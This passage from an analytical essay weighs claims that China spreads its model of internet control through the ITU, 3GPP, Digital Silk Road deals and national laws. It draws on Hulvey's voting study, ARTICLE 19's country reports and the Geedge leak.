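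ITIF's main argument against alarm is that Huawei's role at 3GPP was no larger than its business. It compares a figure of 22.9 per cent for Huawei's approved contributions with the company's 31 per cent share of the equipment market. ITIF calls the first figure an approval rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it is Huawei's share of all approved contributions. The argument is reasonable if the worry is unfair competition, but it is much less reassuring as an answer to Caster, whose argument starts from how China came to supply so much of the world's equipment. ITIF itself cites allegations that Huawei underbid rivals by 60 per cent with state support. A company whose influence is in proportion to its market share can also still use that influence to propose a surveillance standard.

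According to ITIF, two of 3GPP's 710 individual members came from Africa and 18 from the Middle East. If China gains support for its norms from governments that bought its networks, as Caster argues, it can't be gaining much of that support at 3GPP, where those regions have so few members. It would have to do so at the ITU, where every state has a vote.

### Who sided with China in 2012

The most careful test of ITU voting is in the political scientist Rachel Hulvey's *Cyber Sovereignty* (2022), which studies the 2012 conference that rewrote the International Telecommunication Regulations. Unlike ITU Recommendations, the Regulations are a binding treaty. China, Russia and several Arab states wanted the new text to give governments a larger role in running the internet, while the United States wanted to keep the ITU out of it. In the end, 89 states supported the revised treaty and 55 did not.

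Hulvey used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a country changes its odds of voting yes, holding the others constant. The main characteristic was ideology, measured by how far a country's UN voting record is from that of the United States. The model also included membership of the G77, a coalition of developing countries, as well as exports to China, defence agreements with Washington and the number of Digital Silk Road projects in the country.

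Ideology and G77 membership predicted support for the treaty, but dependence on trade with China and defence ties with the United States did not. When Hulvey sorted the countries into three groups, those furthest from the United States supported the treaty by 47 to 2, and those closest opposed it by 42 to 7. The middle group, which included Rwanda and Ethiopia, supported it by 35 to 9 and supplied the majority. Hulvey concludes that China won by presenting the treaty as a defence of sovereignty, an idea that appeals far beyond authoritarian states.

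Countries with more Digital Silk Road projects were also more likely to vote with China in 2012. This doesn't establish the order of events that Caster's argument needs, in which governments bought Chinese systems and then backed China at the ITU. The Digital Silk Road was formally introduced in 2015, and Hulvey's count of projects includes 5G relationships, which no country had in 2012, so at least some of the projects came after the vote. The result fits the reverse explanation about as well, in which governments that already favoured state control were later the most eager to buy Chinese systems.

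The larger claim about persuasion has a similar weakness. Every delegation heard both sides' arguments, so the regression can't distinguish governments that China persuaded from those that already agreed with it. The measure of ideology is also rough, since it places Russia in the liberal group for 2012. Hulvey's reading of the debates gives the claim some support. When the United States proposed a human rights clause for the preamble, China replied that states have rights too, and the African Group then offered wording on every state's right of access to international telecommunication services. That wording passed by 77 votes to 33. But Botswana's delegate argued that a state without access can't offer its citizens online health care or education, a reason that owed little to Beijing. The final preamble also kept a sentence on human rights.

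Even with these faults, the study is serious evidence against the view that China gets its votes at the ITU mainly through economic pressure. It suggests that many governments want more control over the internet for reasons of their own.

### Who runs the ITU

Zhao Houlin of China was the ITU's secretary-general from 2015 to the end of 2022, so Caster was wrong to say that China "nearly" took the top post. New IP and the facial recognition draft both failed during his tenure. A Chinese secretary-general could not get either one through because the ITU's members approve its standards.

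In the 2022 election, Bogdan-Martin beat Ismailov, the Russian candidate who wanted more government control, by 139 votes to 25. The margin surprised industry officials, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). The result is poor evidence of what voters thought of China's ideas, because Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. Lott (2022), in *How China became the standard maker*, thought the invasion might explain part of the commotion around the vote.

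Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed at the next plenipotentiary conference, which ITU member states hold every four years, in Doha in November 2026. She received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia won the other four senior posts, with Seizo Onoe of Japan in charge of standardisation.

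China won another term on the ITU's 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and Cheng Jianjun kept a seat on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the treaty on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Cheng is due to chair the board in 2027, according to *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China has sat on the Council since 1972, so its re-election is little evidence of new influence.

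In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) took the results as a sign that open fights over internet governance were fading. Alexander is a former American official who managed the end of US oversight of ICANN, and has some stake in that conclusion. The article also appeared a week before the conference ended. States had come to Doha with proposals on the ITU's role in internet identifiers and the security of the domain name system. Some wanted to reopen the 2012 treaty, which was still in dispute even though the leadership had changed since 2012. CircleID noted that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled these disputes, and the ITU restricts access to the provisional text.

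### RightsCon and China as a host

Caster's most recent evidence concerns who can take part in international meetings. He was due to speak at the 2026 edition of RightsCon, a large international conference on digital rights run by Access Now, in Lusaka, Zambia. It was cancelled days before it was to begin. In *China's Disruption of RightsCon is a Wake-Up Call*, Caster (2026) wrote that Zambia had in effect cancelled the conference under direct pressure from China. He relied on a statement from Access Now that Chinese diplomats had contacted the Zambian government on 27 April about the participation of people from Taiwan.

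In a press statement that Caster quotes, the Zambian government instead referred to the need for the conference's themes to fit Zambia's "national values" and "policy priorities". Caster reads this as shorthand for avoiding subjects that Beijing dislikes. He also points to a development agreement that China and Zambia had signed on 23 April, with $1.5 billion for energy infrastructure, but offers only the timing as evidence that the money was connected to the cancellation. The article quotes no Chinese official on the cancellation.

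If Access Now's account is right, China clearly used its influence over a poorer government to shut civil society out. That seems at odds with Hulvey's finding that trade dependence didn't affect votes in 2012. Both can be true, because Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than most ITU business, and Beijing may save its pressure for such cases. But RightsCon doesn't write standards, so the episode is evidence of China's methods more than of its influence over technical work.

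Caster thinks that what happened in Lusaka should raise doubts about two standards meetings hosted in China, the IETF's in Shenzhen in March 2026 and the ITU's next World Radiocommunication Conference, to be held in Shanghai in 2027. The concern is fair, because a host government controls visas and could keep out Taiwanese engineers or critics of China. But Caster does not report that anyone was kept out of the Shenzhen meeting, which was the obvious place to look for evidence.

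The radio conference in Shanghai is for revising the treaty on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Huawei took New IP to a different part of the ITU, the standardisation sector, and the host of a radio conference has no way to bring it back. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) nevertheless warned that control of the conference could let Beijing set the rules for the next generation of the internet, and described New IP as still pending in the ITU's study groups.

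Caster also argues that when Chinese officials speak of "true multilateralism" they mean platforms that Beijing can dominate, such as the World Internet Conference and the World AI Conference, both of which China runs. That is a fair description of those two events, but it fits the standards bodies less well. Although Beijing may well prefer forums it controls, it has kept investing in others. Chinese companies have submitted thousands of contributions to 3GPP, where Ericsson and Qualcomm are strong rivals, and Chinese regulators have urged more work at the IETF, where Americans are the largest group.

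## What studies of countries using Chinese technology show

Caster's argument begins with governments that buy Chinese networks and then adopt Chinese rules for them, so the most direct test is to study those governments. ARTICLE 19 has done this for seven countries in two reports. Caster helped write the first, published in 2024, which covers Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand. The second (ARTICLE 19, 2025) covers Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam, and presents Taiwan as a better model.

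### What the Digital Silk Road offers

The Digital Silk Road has no single budget or membership list. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), an Atlantic Council policy brief, describes it as a loose framework in which Beijing sets priorities and companies start and run most of the projects. Some of these projects would have happened anyway. Tencent and Alibaba, for example, presented investments they had already made in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support. The Digital Silk Road label is therefore weak evidence that Beijing planned a project.

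Caster grants that governments have ordinary reasons to accept the offer. Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, and Chinese state banks lend buyers the money for equipment. Chinese companies also sell networks, data centres and applications as a package. A ministry that has bought the network has good reason to buy the cloud service that works best with it, and replacing either one is then expensive. According to Thibaut, the package also includes standards and policy templates.

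This account of how a purchase could lead to a change in the law is plausible, but it explains dependence on a supplier much better than it explains legislation. A city that can't afford to replace its Huawei cameras can still pass a strict privacy law. Huawei claims to have supplied its "Safe City" systems to more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions, including Spain, which has not adopted China's model of internet governance.

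### How ARTICLE 19 chose and studied its cases

For the 2024 report, ARTICLE 19 collected public media reports and asked civil society experts in each country to check them and say which kinds of cooperation worried them most. This is a sensible way to learn what local activists see. For instance, Cambodians told ARTICLE 19 that internet providers increasingly made customers buy Huawei routers. But the method also steers the research towards the most alarming projects.

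The 2025 report has no methods section. ARTICLE 19 mostly compared laws, agreements and official statements, and interviewed some experts. It selected each country "to show how PRC authoritarian models are spreading". Cases chosen this way can show how influence might work, but not how common it is. They leave out governments that bought from Huawei and copied nothing, and those that wrote repressive internet laws without Chinese help.

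| Country | Law or system | Evidence of Chinese influence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 2021 decree on a national internet gateway | Chinese companies dominate its networks; its digital policy cites China as a good example | The government says it studied several countries |
| Malaysia | 2024 cybersecurity law | 2022 memorandum with China | ARTICLE 19 found no direct link to the drafting |
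| Nepal | 2023 policy proposing a gateway | The three largest operators use Chinese equipment | The best-documented Chinese pressure concerns Tibetans |
| Thailand | Gateway proposals in 2015 and 2022 | Several cooperation agreements | Repression began before the Digital Silk Road |
| Indonesia | 2022 data protection law | Memoranda on cybersecurity; Huawei training for officials | The law was partly a response to threats from China |
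| Pakistan | 2016 cybercrime act; new national firewall | Similar provisions; Chinese suppliers | The act is older than the Chinese law it supposedly copied |
| Vietnam | 2018 cybersecurity law | The ministry said it had looked at China's rules | It had looked at other countries too |

The Pakistani case contains a serious chronological error. ARTICLE 19 writes that Pakistan's 2016 act borrows heavily from China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law, but the act could have borrowed only from earlier drafts of that law. In the Vietnamese case, ARTICLE 19 says a future president, in a 2015 book, quoted a speech Xi Jinping gave in 2018. These dates matter because the question is which country copied the other.

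The Indonesian case rests partly on an assumption about a memorandum that Indonesia and China signed in 2017. It provided for sharing "best practices" in cybersecurity, which ARTICLE 19 says "translates to adopting the PRC's practices". Beijing may have hoped for that, but Indonesia's main legal change afterwards was a data protection law, which ARTICLE 19 itself describes as in line with a global trend.

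### Cambodia's gateway and Vietnam's law

Cambodia's February 2021 decree puts the gateway under government control. Operators must block connections that affect "social order, morality, culture, traditions, and customs", among other things, and officials may keep traffic data for a year. The gateway clearly resembles the Great Firewall. The government has not named the builder, but Cambodian experts told ARTICLE 19 they believed it was Huawei or ZTE.

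In June 2024, more than three years after the decree, Caster told Hendrix that the gateway had not been fully rolled out. In 2025, ARTICLE 19 still described it as something Cambodia had "sought to establish". The organisation writes that China may not be the main driver of Cambodia's decline in internet freedom but has supplied the network and know-how that make repression easier, a claim the evidence supports well.

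ARTICLE 19 has better evidence of copying in Vietnam. Vietnam's 2018 law and China's 2017 law both treat political speech as a cybersecurity problem. Both require companies to store data in the country, check users' real names, remove forbidden content and give the authorities user information. Similar texts alone could be a coincidence, but Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told the National Assembly in 2017 that it had looked to China, among other countries, when drafting the law. The Vietnamese Communist Party's newspaper had analysed China's firewall and real-name rules as early as 2011.

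But Vietnam had required foreign internet companies to obey its laws since 2013, and it passed the later law largely to gain control over Facebook and Google. In 2022 it relaxed the storage rule, letting foreign companies keep data abroad if they met its demands on content and user information. The political scientist Nguyễn Khắc Giang says China and Vietnam tend to learn from each other because their ruling parties share an ideology.

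The Vietnamese case supports Caster's view that China's model spreads, but it doesn't fit his account of how it spreads. ARTICLE 19 doesn't describe any Chinese-built network that created a need for a new Vietnamese law. The ideas seem to have passed between the two countries' Communist parties through ministries and newspapers, and they might have done so even if Huawei had sold no equipment abroad.

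### Malaysia, step by step

Malaysia's case has the closest connection to the ITU. In 2022, during the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, Malaysia's communications ministry signed a cybersecurity memorandum with China's industry ministry. It covered policy, standards, training and public awareness. Malaysia's minister said Chinese best practice and expertise would improve the country's cybersecurity. Neither government has published the memorandum.

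In April 2024 Malaysia's parliament passed a cybersecurity bill. It classes communications as "critical information infrastructure", which ARTICLE 19 fears could bring the media under security rules. It also requires licences for a broad range of activities and lets officials search premises and seize material without independent review. In the conversation with Hendrix, Caster mentioned the memorandum and the law one after the other as an example of "close collaboration and learning".

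The two governments had agreed to discuss cybersecurity policy before Malaysia legislated, but this does not show that the discussions changed the bill. ARTICLE 19 concedes that there "doesn't appear to have been any direct link" during the drafting. Malaysia also changed government between the two events. The prime minister who took office in late 2022 was more favourable to Huawei than some of his predecessors, but he might have wanted the law anyway. Malaysian authorities were already using a 1998 communications act against online speech, and had opened 444 investigations under one of its sections between 2020 and January 2023.

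Showing causation would require the text of the memorandum and a record of who advised the drafters. It would also help to know whether officials had planned the bill before 2022. The most persuasive textual evidence would be an unusual clause found in Chinese and Malaysian law but not in other countries' laws. A category of critical infrastructure is too common to be good evidence. Taiwan's cybersecurity act, which ARTICLE 19 praises, also imposes duties on critical infrastructure operators.

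The ITU played a small part. Ministers met and signed a bilateral memorandum at its conference. Nothing in ARTICLE 19's account suggests that the memorandum led Malaysia to support a Chinese proposal there, or that an ITU Recommendation shaped the Malaysian law.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to settle. In July 2022, Thailand's Royal Gazette announced a cybersecurity memorandum with China. When ARTICLE 19 tried to learn more through an intermediary, the Thai foreign ministry denied that the memorandum existed. Such secrecy is a good reason for suspicion and explains why ARTICLE 19 often lacks proof. But outsiders can't assume that a hidden agreement contains a model censorship law, because it could instead contain a promise to hold two workshops a year.

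### How much of the evidence is about standards

The main figure in both reports comes from China's second Belt and Road Forum, which ended in 2019 with 85 standards agreements with 49 countries. ARTICLE 19 adds that China has signed memoranda on standardisation with Vietnam, Myanmar and Indonesia since 2015, none of which are public. According to Thibaut, the total had reportedly reached 108 agreements by 2025, with 65 partners including regional bodies and institutions as well as countries.

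These totals show that China puts a lot of effort into standards diplomacy, but not how many of the agreements concern the internet. Thibaut says China uses such agreements to tie loans for large projects, such as railways, to Chinese technical standards. A railway built to Chinese specifications may commit a country to Chinese trains for decades, but it doesn't affect what people can read online. ARTICLE 19 doesn't identify any digital standard that a country adopted under one of these agreements and later supported at the ITU.

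Most of the remaining evidence concerns laws, which each country's parliament or ministries write, and equipment, which governments and operators buy. ARTICLE 19 sometimes uses "standards" so loosely that it blurs the difference between these and technical standards. For example, it warns that Pakistan appears to be adopting "Chinese-style AI standards" instead of globally accepted ones from bodies such as the IEEE, ISO and the ITU. Here it presents the ITU as an alternative to Chinese influence, although Caster argues that this influence is growing in the ITU, among other bodies.

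Thailand would be a good place to study whether contracts with Chinese companies affect a country's positions at the ITU. ARTICLE 19 reports that the digital ministry, which has close ties to Chinese technology companies, is the only Thai ministry that attends ITU meetings, but it does not say what the ministry's delegates did there. A researcher could compare their positions on Chinese proposals before and after the largest Chinese contracts.

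Thibaut cites a statistical study that comes closer to this kind of test. Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner found that countries receiving more of China's commercially oriented state finance voted more like China in the UN General Assembly, especially if they were democracies. This partly supports Caster's idea that economic ties bring diplomatic backing. But the association doesn't establish that the money came first or changed the votes, and the General Assembly doesn't set technical standards. Hulvey looked at the ITU in 2012 and found no such effect from trade dependence.

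### The Geedge leak

The strongest new evidence about exported censorship comes from a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of the Great Firewall. Journalists and human rights organisations published findings from the leak in September 2025. The documents showed that Geedge had supplied censorship and surveillance systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

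In 2025, ARTICLE 19 could say only that Pakistan's upgraded filtering system seemed to use Chinese technology, because there were no public procurement records. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control*, published later that year, identified Geedge as a supplier.

The leak shows what a company sold and to whom, which makes it much better evidence than a comparison of laws. But Pakistan had bought its previous filtering system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and Amnesty found that the new one also used American and French technology. Pakistan evidently wanted to filter the internet before it found a Chinese supplier, much as China wanted a firewall when it relied on Cisco to build one, as Caster recalls. These customers also didn't need an ITU standard, because each bought a working product that no international body had to approve.

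### What Caster and ARTICLE 19 propose

As a first remedy, Caster called for "concrete resources invested in real alternatives that respect human rights" in the statement that launched ARTICLE 19's 2024 report, *China*. Wealthy democracies and their development banks would have to provide most of the money, and they are far behind China. Thibaut cites a US government estimate that China provided $679 billion for infrastructure in five sectors between 2013 and 2021, compared with $76 billion from the United States. ARTICLE 19 also wanted the United States to expand a digital programme run by its aid agency, USAID, but the US government closed the agency in 2025.

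Cheaper networks would help most in countries that buy Chinese equipment mainly for its price. The case for funding there is strong even if Caster is wrong about Beijing's intentions, because people would get better connections and their governments would have a real choice of supplier. Cheaper networks would not be enough for a government that wants censorship.

Caster also wants governments and companies to assess a network's effects on human rights before building it, and to publish their agreements with China. ARTICLE 19 suggests that each country create a national database of these agreements. This would be difficult where governments have the most to hide, because they would have to create the databases themselves. Malaysia had no national right-to-information law when ARTICLE 19 wrote, and Cambodia had closed an independent news outlet that investigated Chinese projects.

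Companies may be easier to persuade. ARTICLE 19 points to Telenor, a Norwegian company that is one of the main owners of Malaysia's largest mobile operator, which buys from both Huawei and ZTE. Campaigners in Norway could press Telenor to demand an assessment and publish it, but the UN principles on business and human rights they would cite are voluntary.

Publicity can help stall surveillance projects in countries with open politics. Catherine Tai told Hendrix that a plan for Huawei to install thousands of cameras around Manila stalled after Filipino citizens and journalists objected. Raising similar objections would be far more dangerous in Cambodia or Vietnam. Tai also said that people in poorer countries often have more urgent worries than data.

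ARTICLE 19 wants multistakeholder governance in international bodies and more funding for people from the Indo-Pacific to attend standards meetings. Donors could fund attendance at the IETF without Beijing's consent. At the ITU, member states would first have to change delegations and membership rules as OHCHR recommended.

ARTICLE 19 gives Taiwan the largest role in its proposals. Taiwan's government consults the public online about draft laws, and after citizens questioned its plans for inspecting private companies, officials clarified which organisations the cybersecurity act would cover. In 2021 the government suspended an electronic identity card after civil society groups objected on privacy grounds. ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that Taiwan's digital ministry won't publish its list of banned products, and that in 2017 lawmakers from the ruling party tried to write cyber sovereignty into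 law.

Taiwan is a useful example of how to write internet rules in public, even while its government agencies faced an average of 2.4 million cyberattacks a day in 2024. Its example is less obviously helpful to a minister who needs a cheap mobile network next year. Taiwan also isn't a member of the ITU, and Beijing works to keep it out of international meetings, as the cancellation of RightsCon suggested. Other governments would have to invite Taiwanese experts to regional projects and accept some anger from Beijing.

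Finally, Caster demands that democracies and their companies stop using the excuse "if not us, then China". He had heard a version of it from the embassy official promoting a company for Cambodia's gateway. Caster is right that the excuse fails as a defence, because the gateway would do the same harm whoever built it. It is tempting because a seller who refuses such a contract may lose the money without preventing the project.

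Export controls would make refusing a sale depend less on each company's conscience. ARTICLE 19 asks democracies not to sell infrastructure or dual-use technology where the risk of abuse is high. This is harder to apply than a ban on selling firewalls, because a tool such as deep packet inspection can help an operator manage congestion as well as block a newspaper's website. Officials would have to judge each sale by the buyer's laws and record, often while the seller lobbied them to approve it.
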